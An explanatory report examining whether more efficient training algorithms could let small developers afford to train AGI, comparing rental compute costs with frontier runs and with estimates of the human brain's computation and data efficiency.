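# Could more efficient algorithms put AGI within reach of small developers?

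## What does it mean for AGI to be within reach of a small developer?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. The organisations closest to building one are large companies, and money is a main reason, since the computing for one leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost depends on the price of computing and on how much computing a given level of ability requires, which researchers keep reducing. If they reduced it enough, a university group or a start-up could train an AGI with money it can already raise. This possibility also matters for policy, because several laws and proposed international agreements use computing power to identify risky projects.

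### Training, running and counting operations

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a developer has the network predict enormous amounts of text, piece by piece, and adjusts the numbers so that later predictions are slightly better. Developers usually measure the result by pretraining loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes this loss as a gauge of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success.

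After training, a model's numbers stay fixed, and anyone with a copy can use it to answer questions with a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. Running an AGI on little computation is therefore a much weaker condition than training one on little, and people often mistake estimates of one for estimates of the other. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave 75% odds that a single gaming PC of that year could run an AGI at human speed, once the AGI's developers had spent a few years refining it. Byrnes set the bar for AGI at the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate doesn't cover training, and Byrnes observed that the ratio of training computation to running computation is about ten million times lower when estimated from human brains than when extrapolated from language models.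 Byrnes had no good explanation for the difference. "Within reach" refers to training, and a person who can run an AGI that somebody else trained may be nowhere near able to train one.

Researchers measure a model's training compute by counting the arithmetic operations used to train it. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that most cost estimates use as their unit, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, but it runs well below that in a real training run because it spends much of its time waiting for data.

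Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute. Suppose an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score on a test and a new one needs only a quarter of that, 2.5×10²³. The new method then has a compute-equivalent gain of four. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, multiplies this gain by the training compute to get "effective compute". A developer who uses the full 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 4×10²⁴, because the old method would have needed that much for the same result. Developers can therefore use the new method to reach the old score at a quarter of the cost, or to reach a higher score at the old cost. Falling costs do not automatically narrow the gap between developers, because those with plenty of money can take the higher score while those with little will want the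 saving.

OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, the company's large model of 2020, but does substantially better on a standard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A contributor to Epoch AI's newsletter, not speaking for the institute, gives a personal best guess of around tenfold a year for such efficiency gains, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. Much of the measured gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. An improvement also need not help a small training run as much as a large one, so a single multiplier may not apply to both.

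### What a small budget buys

In this report, a small developer is a person, university group, volunteer project or start-up that can spend at most about $10 million on a training run. An enthusiast or doctoral student might be able to spend $10,000, a well-funded academic group $1 million, and a start-up with investors $10 million.

To turn dollars into FLOP one needs the speed of a chip, the share of that speed a training run achieves in practice (its utilisation) and the hourly rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

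cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

In 2025, 3×10²³ FLOP cost roughly $200,000, or one dollar for every 1.5×10¹⁸ FLOP. The table applies that rate alongside a more cautious one, calculated from the formula with an H100 rented at $3.99 an hour and a utilisation of 35%, the top of Denain and Wu's range for pretraining.

| Budget | FLOP at the 2025 rate | FLOP at $3.99 per chip-hour | What $3.99 an hour rents |
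|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.5×10²² | 3×10²¹ | 8 chips for 13 days |
| $1 million | 1.5×10²⁴ | 3×10²³ | about 115 chips for 90 days |
| $10 million | 1.5×10²⁵ | 3×10²⁴ | about 1,160 chips for 90 days |

The cloud company Lambda listed the $3.99 price in October 2026, up from $2.99 in 2025, according to a price comparison by IntuitionLabs. Chip rents used to fall steadily, but demand for AI services reversed the trend, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* recorded a 40% rise in H100 rents. Lower prices are still available. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a median posted price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for chips of the H100's generation. At that price, $10 million pays for about 8×10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can also round numbers more coarsely during training, which raises a chip's top speed by about half, according to Denain and Wu's figures. A careful buyer who combines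 cheap chips with coarse rounding gets fairly close to the 2025 rate. The figures in the table's second column are best read as upper limits, too high by a factor of up to five.

These budgets are far below those at the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day and the companies that train them. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP and cost $490 million, for 246 million chip-hours at about $2 each. That is 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, two thirds of the 2025 rate, so the conversion is reasonably accurate. The run was about 33 times larger than the most that $10 million would buy, 330 times larger than the $1 million tier allows and 33,000 times larger than the $10,000 tier allows. Frontier runs also use far more hardware. For GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of early 2025, Epoch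 AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s that ran for three to five and a half months.

Grok 4 may be a poor guide to what a leading model needs, though. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some record-setters, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). At Grok 4's price per operation, that is under $100 million, or less than ten times the $10 million ceiling. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and many of the models used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same thread that "most" allows for the strongest models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guessed about 3×10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 and 1.5×10²⁷ for the next pretraining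 run Anthropic planned. These are an outsider's inferences, but all the public information is consistent with a frontier run of between a few times 10²⁵ and a few times 10²⁶ FLOP.

A small developer with $10 million can now buy about as many operations as went into a leading model less than three years ago, and today's methods would get more out of them. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of early 2024, took about 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP, and that its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took 3.6×10²⁵. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI inferred both compute figures from test scores, so they are rough.

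The price of the final run also leaves out most of what a developer spends on computing. Before a company commits to a run, it tests ideas at smaller scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went to the final runs of released models. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. At those proportions, a developer that spends $10 million on a final run would spend $45 million to $100 million on computing in total, and a start-up with $10 million in all could spend only $1 million to $2 million on the run. A follower may be able to skip much of the exploration by copying what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle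 the question.

Nobody knows how much compute an AGI would take. If it took as much as Grok 4 did, a compute-equivalent gain of 33 would cut the cost to $10 million at the 2025 rate, and a gain of 33,000 would cut it to a student's budget. If present methods would need a hundred times more compute than any run so far, the required gains would be a hundred times larger.

### A small group or a large industry?

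Ten years ago, the most expensive training run in the world cost less than $1 million, as Poleg shows in *The price of the frontier* using Epoch AI's database. A good university group could have paid for it, so small developers could keep up without a breakthrough. In that sense, a much cheaper way to train would return them to a position they once held.

The expectation that such a group would build AGI is older still. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of AI, who thought a small group was more likely to build AGI than a large industry. He also believed AGI could run on very little hardware. Byrnes quotes an exchange in which the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how much better algorithms could get on existing machines. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably get human-level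 intelligence running at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that the best that humans could manage might be "AGI on a home computer from 1995".

Byrnes, who is sympathetic to the idea of cheap AGI, found no written argument for these figures and doubted that a 286 would be enough. The chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what a competent person knows about the world. More importantly, Yudkowsky himself said that getting the hardware requirement fairly close to the 1995 computer might take a hundred years, or a thousand. His remark was a guess about the hardware needed to run an AGI once progress ends, so it gives no date by which a small group could train one.

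Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expected AGI to come from a large industry instead. He reasoned that a technology promising enormous profits attracts many firms early, and they build crude and costly versions before anyone builds an elegant one. By the time AGI is feasible, a small group would be competing with companies that had already made most of the available improvements.

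So far, spending has fit Christiano's view. Poleg's series rises from under $1 million to hundreds of millions, including a roughly tenfold increase since GPT-4 in 2023, and Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies probably wouldn't have paid those sums if they had known of a cheaper way to build the same models. This is strong evidence about the methods people have used, but weaker evidence about AGI itself, because budgets could rise like this whether or not someone was about to discover a cheaper method.

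If models under 10²⁶ FLOP can lead the field, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests, the size of a single run distinguishes large developers from small ones less clearly than it did. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding that figure in any one run. Kaplan added that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Even a modest run can therefore depend on a vast research programme that requires a large industry.

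### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments that small developers could build AGI often start from the efficiency of the human brain and reach their conclusion within a few sentences. They depend on three claims: that there is an algorithm for AGI that needs little compute, that someone will find it soon, and that a small developer would then matter. Someone can accept any one of these claims and still doubt the next.

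Whether an algorithm could achieve AGI with little computing power is a question about what is possible, not about when it will happen. A working example would settle it, and so would a sound argument about the minimum computing power that intelligence requires. Yudkowsky's claim that AGI could run on a home computer is about possibility in this sense, so someone could fully accept it and still expect no such program this century.

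Whether someone will find the algorithm soon depends on how fast efficiency is improving, how many people are looking and whether they can test their ideas cheaply. Byrnes thinks a start-up or university group could well be first, partly because people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones. Who finds it also matters, because if a large company makes the discovery and keeps it secret, training becomes cheap only for that company.

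Even if everyone had the more efficient algorithm, a small developer might not matter, because large developers could use it too. If the algorithm multiplied effective compute by 33, the $10 million project would have the effective compute of Grok 4, but a company that repeated a run of Grok 4's size would have 33 times as much. Byrnes takes this objection seriously but rejects it, arguing that some harms depend on what a system can do, not on how it compares with others. An AGI able to design and release a deadly virus would be dangerous on a gaming PC even if a far more intelligent one were running in a data centre, unless the owners of the more intelligent one used it to protect everyone else. Byrnes doubts that they would, and points out that powerful institutions full of intelligent people have so far failed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

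## What does a brain running on twenty watts prove?

The human brain is the closest thing to a working example of cheap general intelligence. It draws about as much power as a dim light bulb, and people often treat that as proof that AGI won't need a data centre. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The human brain is generally intelligent.
2. It runs on about 20 watts.
3. It is a physical device, so another physical device could do what it does.
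4. General intelligence therefore doesn't require a data centre.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that the brain is intelligent, physical and uses little power. It follows that a device could think on 20 watts. But small developers can't buy such a device, so they rent chips. Their bill depends on how many operations the work takes, which nobody can work out from the brain's power use.

### Energy and operations

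The brain could run on 20 watts because its hardware performs a vast number of operations using very little energy for each, or because its algorithm needs few operations. Only an efficient algorithm would save a developer money on ordinary chips. If the efficiency is in the hardware, a chip following the brain's method would still have to perform the same vast number of operations.

The brain's hardware probably explains some of its efficiency. A computer stores numbers in memory and moves them to the processor whenever a calculation needs them. In the brain, the connections between nerve cells both store what a person has learned and take part in the calculation, so the data hardly move. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, considers whether machines built this way could match the brain's wattage. If they could, electricity bills would fall, but the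 number of operations would stay the same.

Electricity is a small part of the price of training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the industry's energy use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*). The brain alone, at twenty watts, uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years, which would cost $530 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would use about 170 million kilowatt-hours if every chip drew 700 watts, the maximum for an H100. That is about 33,000 times as much as the brain uses, but at the same rate it would cost $17 million, less than 4% of the training run's estimated price.

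Byrnes wrote in the discussion under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that running an AGI on a machine that used a thousand times the brain's energy would cost $2 an hour in electricity, less than the minimum wage where he lives.

### How many operations would match a brain?

The best-known attempt to answer this is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and looked for a number of FLOP per second that would be enough for any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. That number could be higher than necessary. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), explains that counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many are enough for a new one, but a better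 design might need fewer.

Carlsmith tried four methods and gives most weight to the mechanistic one, which counts the signals that brain cells send each other. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, connected by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Each neuron sends an electrical pulse, or spike, on average once every one to ten seconds. Multiplying the number of synapses by the spike rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses per second. A simple model of how one arriving spike affects the receiving cell takes about one FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, partly because some of the changes involved happen slowly, and expects the brain's other chemical and electrical signals to add little.

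This result depends on how much biological detail a model can omit. One neural network imitates a single neuron very closely, and modelling the whole brain that way would take about 10²¹ FLOP per second. But neurons are noisy and duplicate each other's work, so modelling each one separately may be wasteful. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive.

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, at least roughly, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations per second, which scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the brain. But Moravec counted only the detection of edges and motion, and the retina does more. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output in detail give 10¹⁶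 to 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the brain. Carlsmith also compared the visual cortex with a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, which gave 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP per second. That range depends on what Carlsmith calls "very made-up" guesses about how much of the cortex does comparable work and how far the program falls short of human sight.

Only the limit method uses the 20 watts. According to Landauer's principle in physics, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7×10²¹ FLOP per second. So the wattage alone doesn't rule out a brain that does millions of times more work than the 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that Carlsmith settles on. Even this ceiling isn't strict, because the brain may not erase bits the way a computer does. Byrnes doubts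 that the brain comes close to it, since a neuron spends much of its energy sending spikes down long fibres, which moves information without computing anything.

Last, the communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how much information it can move around, since processors that can't get data sit idle. Christiano's loose estimate put the brain at or below the level of the V100, an older data-centre chip that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and got 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but Carlsmith didn't vet either figure.

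Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. All the methods are limited by how little we know about what neurons compute, so the overlap between their estimates is weaker support than it looks. Carlsmith acknowledges that the experts who agreed to talk may also have leaned towards low numbers. But the central estimate could be much too low and running a brain-like system still wouldn't take a frontier cluster. At peak speed, one H100 would supply the 10¹⁵ FLOP per second of Carlsmith's central estimate, and a hundred would supply 10¹⁷.

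### Byrnes's lower estimate

Byrnes starts from the mechanistic method and arrives at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second or less. He prefers the lower count of 10¹⁴ synapses because the higher one seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk and from a calculation that assumes every neuron has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He also thinks one spike every ten seconds is closer to the truth than one a second. He considers one FLOP enough for each spike that reaches a synapse, citing a model in which a neuron's branches do little more than combine their inputs with logical ANDs and ORs.

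A programmer who understood how the brain learns could write the method directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. Byrnes guesses that this would bring a much larger reduction, cutting the operations by a further factor of about a hundred. He gives the example of a laptop, which can multiply two numbers almost instantly but takes far longer if it has to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication. Another of his examples is a games console from 1990 that ran at 3 megahertz. In 2011 a programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a PC a thousand times faster, although rougher imitations had run well on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

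Simulation can clearly waste a factor of a hundred or more in computation. That does not show that simulating neurons wastes as much, and Byrnes says he offers no justification for the number. His upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which he regards as cautious, does not depend on it. Other people expect AGI to need far more computation. When he wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3×10¹⁷ FLOP per second for an AGI five years after its first demonstration, although Metaculus set a lower bar for AGI than he did.

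A computer also needs memory for what it has learned. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. He reasoned that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, that a compressed GPT-3 takes up 100 gigabytes, and that GPT-3 holds perhaps a hundred times more of this knowledge than a person does. That gives one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and ten for all of it. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second would accumulate ten gigabytes in 25 years.

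In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader pointed to people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes said the correction made little difference to the conclusion. But it matters for the gaming PC, because the graphics card in the estimate, Nvidia's RTX 4090, has only 24 gigabytes of memory. An ordinary person may store much less than the new limit, but the card no longer clearly has memory to spare.

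### The price of thirty years

All these figures are for running a brain-like system. Ajeya Cotra extended them to training in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world. A brain learns while it runs, so one can estimate its training compute by multiplying its operations per second by the time a person takes to grow up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is 10²⁴ FLOP at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²³ at Byrnes's 10¹⁴.

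The table shows the cost of several versions of the calculation at the 2025 rate and at the more conservative $3.99 per chip-hour. The last column shows how long one RTX 4090 would take at its full speed of 8.3×10¹³ FLOP per second.

| Assumed FLOP per second | FLOP in thirty years | Price at the 2025 rate | Price at $3.99 per chip-hour | Time on one gaming GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² (Byrnes, with the hundredfold saving) | 10²¹ | $670 | $3,200 | 140 days |
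| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes) | 10²³ | $67,000 | $320,000 | 38 years |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 10²⁴ | $670,000 | $3.2 million | 380 years |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's main range) | 10²⁶ | $67 million | $320 million | 38,000 years |

A start-up with $10 million could pay for a lifetime of the brain's computation at Carlsmith's central estimate, and a well-funded academic group could at Byrnes's estimate. Neither could afford it at the top of Carlsmith's range. Small developers could therefore afford the training run if a chip could learn as the brain does, using about as many operations as the brain performs on the middling estimates.

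The table gives much less support to the idea of training an AGI at home. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, guesses that something like one gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. Without the hundredfold saving, that would take decades or centuries. With it, training would take 140 days if the card never had to wait for data, or about 400 days at a more realistic 35% of full speed. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s instead. At the same 35%, these would need about eleven months for 10²³ FLOP and three days for 10²¹.

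A system trained in 140 days would also have to take in thirty years of experience, from childhood through early adulthood, at about 80 times normal speed. Byrnes thinks video, books and virtual environments would make this possible. A system that had to learn mostly by handling real objects and talking to people could not learn that fast, however cheap its computing was.

One lifetime of learning may also be too little, because a person typically masters one or two professions and an AGI should be able to do nearly all of them. Suppose it had to study 100 professions for ten years each. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that would add about 3×10²⁵ FLOP, or $21 million at the 2025 rate; at 10¹⁴, it would add $2.1 million. Professions overlap somewhat, so this estimate is probably too pessimistic. Byrnes would also object that general intelligence is the ability to work out an unfamiliar subject, so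 an AGI wouldn't need to study every subject in advance.

Cotra gave the lifetime sum only 5% of the weight in her forecast and first multiplied it by about 1,000, which brings the central figure to 10²⁷ FLOP, or $670 million at the 2025 rate. Her reasons included that existing AI models need much more data than a person ever sees, and that human inventions tend to take far more energy to manufacture than their natural counterparts. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, answers that a method like the brain's should need about as little data as a brain. He adds that the conversion from neurons to FLOP already allows for the inefficiency of human-made hardware, so a further penalty counts it twice.

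The reply about double counting is convincing as far as hardware goes. But Cotra's factor also covers the chance that human programmers will find a worse algorithm than evolution did. Byrnes avoids that problem by making three assumptions that he doesn't fully believe: that the brain's method is different from today's neural networks, that people can understand it, and that they will eventually find it.

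### The cost of fetching data

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, thinks that counting operations leaves out the main constraint, which is fetching data from memory. A GPU reaches its advertised speed when it uses each number it fetches many times. An RTX 4090 can do about 10¹⁴ operations per second but can fetch only about 10¹² bytes per second. If it has to fetch every synapse's value from memory for a single operation, the card is idle 99% of the time, and matching a brain that does 10¹⁴ operations per second takes a hundred cards. The brain's wiring is also sparse, meaning that most pairs of neurons aren't connected. GPUs work best on full grids of numbers, so a GPU simulating the brain would waste many of its operations multiplying by zero.

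In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimates that a thirty-year human "training run" takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP and fetches a similar number of bytes from memory. GPUs perform 100 to 1,000 operations in the time they take to fetch one byte. In the worst case, where memory speed limits the entire run, the $670,000 lifetime could instead cost $67 million to $670 million, which small developers could not afford.

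Developers of language models avoid most of this penalty during training by processing many pieces of text together, so that the GPU fetches each number once and uses it for all of them. A brain-like learner might be trained the same way if it could pool the experience of many copies running in parallel. If each experience had to build on the one before, as in a single childhood, the GPU would spend much more of its time waiting for data. The size of the penalty therefore depends on details of an algorithm that nobody has found yet.

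Byrnes replies that a computer needn't fetch 10¹⁴ values, because the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses hold far less information than their number suggests. An RTX 4090 could read through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second, and people don't consult everything they know for each thought anyway, as they often need a hint to remember something. Cannell answers that a system that stores knowledge compactly must do more calculation to use it. Byrnes estimates that GPT-3, which does store its knowledge compactly, still uses about a tenth as many operations per "thought" as the comparable parts of the brain. Cannell redid the calculation and found the two roughly equal. Neither estimate settles the matter, because GPT-3 was much less capable than a person.

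The corrected memory estimate helps Cannell here, because at 100 gigabytes the same card could read the data at most ten times a second, even if the data fitted. The objection is serious for a single gaming PC but less so for a developer with $10 million, who can rent hundreds of chips and spread the data across them. Cannell expected AGI to take roughly the training compute of GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2×10²⁵ FLOP. That would cost about $13 million at the 2025 rate, slightly over the small developer's limit. Grok 4 used 25 times as much compute and is not an AGI, so the methods behind today's models evidently need more compute than Cannell expected.

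### What evolution had already worked out

The lifetime sum leaves out the evolution of the newborn's brain. Evolution tested nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, and every baby starts with the result. If developers had to repeat that search by computer, the thirty years of learning would be a small part of the total computation.

Byrnes answers that evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters. Each is one of four possibilities, or two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, and much of it concerns the rest of the body. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so the genome is far too small to specify the strength of each one. A baby must inherit something more like a recipe, with instructions for how to grow and connect the neurons, which things to want or fear, and how to learn everything else.

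There is also evidence that the brain's design is general-purpose. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, and relatively little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design later invented farming, computers and space rockets, none of which had anything to do with survival on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that a small team might be able to work out evolution's fine-tuning, such as the layout of the network and the settings of its learning rules, by trial and error.

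This is a good argument that the brain's starting program is short compared with what an adult knows, but a much weaker one that the program is easy to find. Something short can still be hard to find, like the combination of a safe. And 750 megabytes isn't small for a program if much of it turns out to matter. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, one critic pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to work it out. The brain, the critic added, looks far more complicated than a language model.

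Evolution also had constraints that engineers don't face. Brains had to be made of slow, unreliable cells, fit inside a skull and run on food, and evolution could never start over. Byrnes believes the whole cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is a way of coping with slow nerve signals, a problem chips don't have. Evolution also hardly selected for scientific talent. So engineers might eventually need fewer operations than the brain uses, even if they struggled to match its design at first.

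If whoever discovers a working method publishes it, other developers have to pay only for the training run, not for the search. A small developer might therefore benefit from a discovery it could never have afforded to make.

### An existence proof has no date

If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, computers have been fast enough for years. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer performed about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 2020, 400 times that estimate. But fast hardware has not been enough to produce the software. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the six or so layers of the cortex do, but the theories contradict each other, and the simulations based on them can't do anything practical.

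Cotra estimated that if the lifetime sum were roughly right, a company could have trained a transformative system for between $30 million and $1 billion. None had done so, which she took as evidence against cheap AGI. Byrnes replies that no company can use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. That would be equally true after another fifty years of failure, so it gives no reason to expect success soon. The failure is some evidence that the method is hard to find, but little evidence about how much it would cost to use once found.

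Byrnes uses causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, to show that a simple solution can be hard to find. By his account, researchers were confused about it for decades, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others set out a simple framework. The example can't show that intelligence also has a simple solution, and Byrnes relies on the brain itself for that claim.

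In June 2025, Byrnes forecast that a new kind of AI was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, and he stressed that nobody knows. His biggest worry about the hardware estimate is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with more computing power. AGI could then arrive while training still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, even though a far cheaper method was possible.

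## Does human learning from little data point to a cheaper algorithm?

Children learn to talk, read and reason from far less language than developers feed into a model. Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience, and people seem to have much more of it than machines. This could matter for the cost of training, because the computation in a training run is roughly the amount of data multiplied by the operations performed on each piece. A method that needed only as much language as a child gets would use thousands of times less computation, provided it performed no more operations on each word than today's methods do.

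### A child's words and a model's tokens

According to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a child in the United States has typically met fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence. The figure comes from day-long audio recordings of children under four, so it is an extrapolation for later years and probably leaves out reading. Reading for an hour a day from age seven to thirteen, at 200 words a minute, would add about 26 million words.

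Developers measure text in tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 2026 model on more than 32 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek's total is about 24 trillion words, or 240,000 times the child's 100 million.

### Is the comparison fair?

Children learn from what they see as well as from words, but sight is unlikely to explain most of the gap. If the eyes send the brain about a megabyte a second, a 13-year-old has received roughly 2×10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, more than all the text in DeepSeek's collection. Measured in bytes, then, the child has not learned from less data. But one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and children born blind learn to talk and reason without any visual data.

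A baby also starts with whatever evolution built in, while a model starts from random numbers. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that what children hear fits endless possible grammars, and that they settle on the right one because they are born with constraints specific to language. Experiments with small models count against the strong form of this idea. In Wilcox and colleagues' study, the best models had no built-in grammar, but after training on 100 million words or fewer they came within a few percentage points of people at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* describes a model that similarly learned word meanings without preprogrammed assumptions. Inherited structure may still matter a great deal for abilities other than language.

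Children also influence what they learn from. They point, ask and pick things up, and adults respond with gestures and simpler words. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* presents a framework in which children outpace AI because of how they learn, not how much information they receive. Programmers could try to copy this advantage if it comes from choosing what to learn next, but it would be harder to reproduce if it depends on a patient adult. Wilcox and colleagues point out that models have an advantage too, because their text is already divided into words, which a child has to pick out of a continuous stream of sound.

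The biggest distortion in this comparison is probably that the model learns much more than the child does. DeepSeek's collection includes scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and text in many languages. Any learner would have to get the information in a million books from somewhere, so much of the extra text is needed for the extra knowledge. But the extra knowledge can't easily account for the whole ratio. If a current model knew a thousand times as much as a teenager, it would still have used 240 times as much text for each thing it knew.

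### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual academic contest begun in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. Entrants train on at most 100 million words in the main Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. In the first two years they could repeat the text as often as they liked. More repetition produced better scores in 2024, which favoured groups with more computing power, so the organisers limited entrants to the equivalent of ten passes through the text (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025).

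The most successful entrants change the prediction exercise or the design of the network. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, combines guessing the next word with filling in blanks. The organisers retrained it under the new limit as a benchmark for 2025, and its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks in Strict. The winning entry on those tasks, a diffusion model that learns to restore missing words, scored 58.4. In Strict-Small, the winners blanked out the words that were hardest for their model to predict and scored 58.3, one point above the best GPT-BERT. A separate prize for behaving like a human reader or learner went to other systems, including one in Strict-Small that divides its work among several specialised parts.

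One year's progress was thus small or absent on the language tasks. Charpentier and colleagues also found no strong link between FLOP and scores in the two text-only tracks. These runs are also cheap. The larger GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The whole run takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which costs less than a dollar at the 2025 rate.

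The models do best on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair. Some 2025 entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On GLUE, a broader set of language-understanding tasks, they fell short of both Llama and people. The organisers also hoped to have the models learn tasks from a few examples in the prompt, but found that models trained on so little data couldn't do this reliably. They cite earlier research in which the mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, roughly 20 to 40 times the Strict budget. This failure matters more for AGI than the grammar scores, because learning unfamiliar tasks quickly is a large part of general intelligence.

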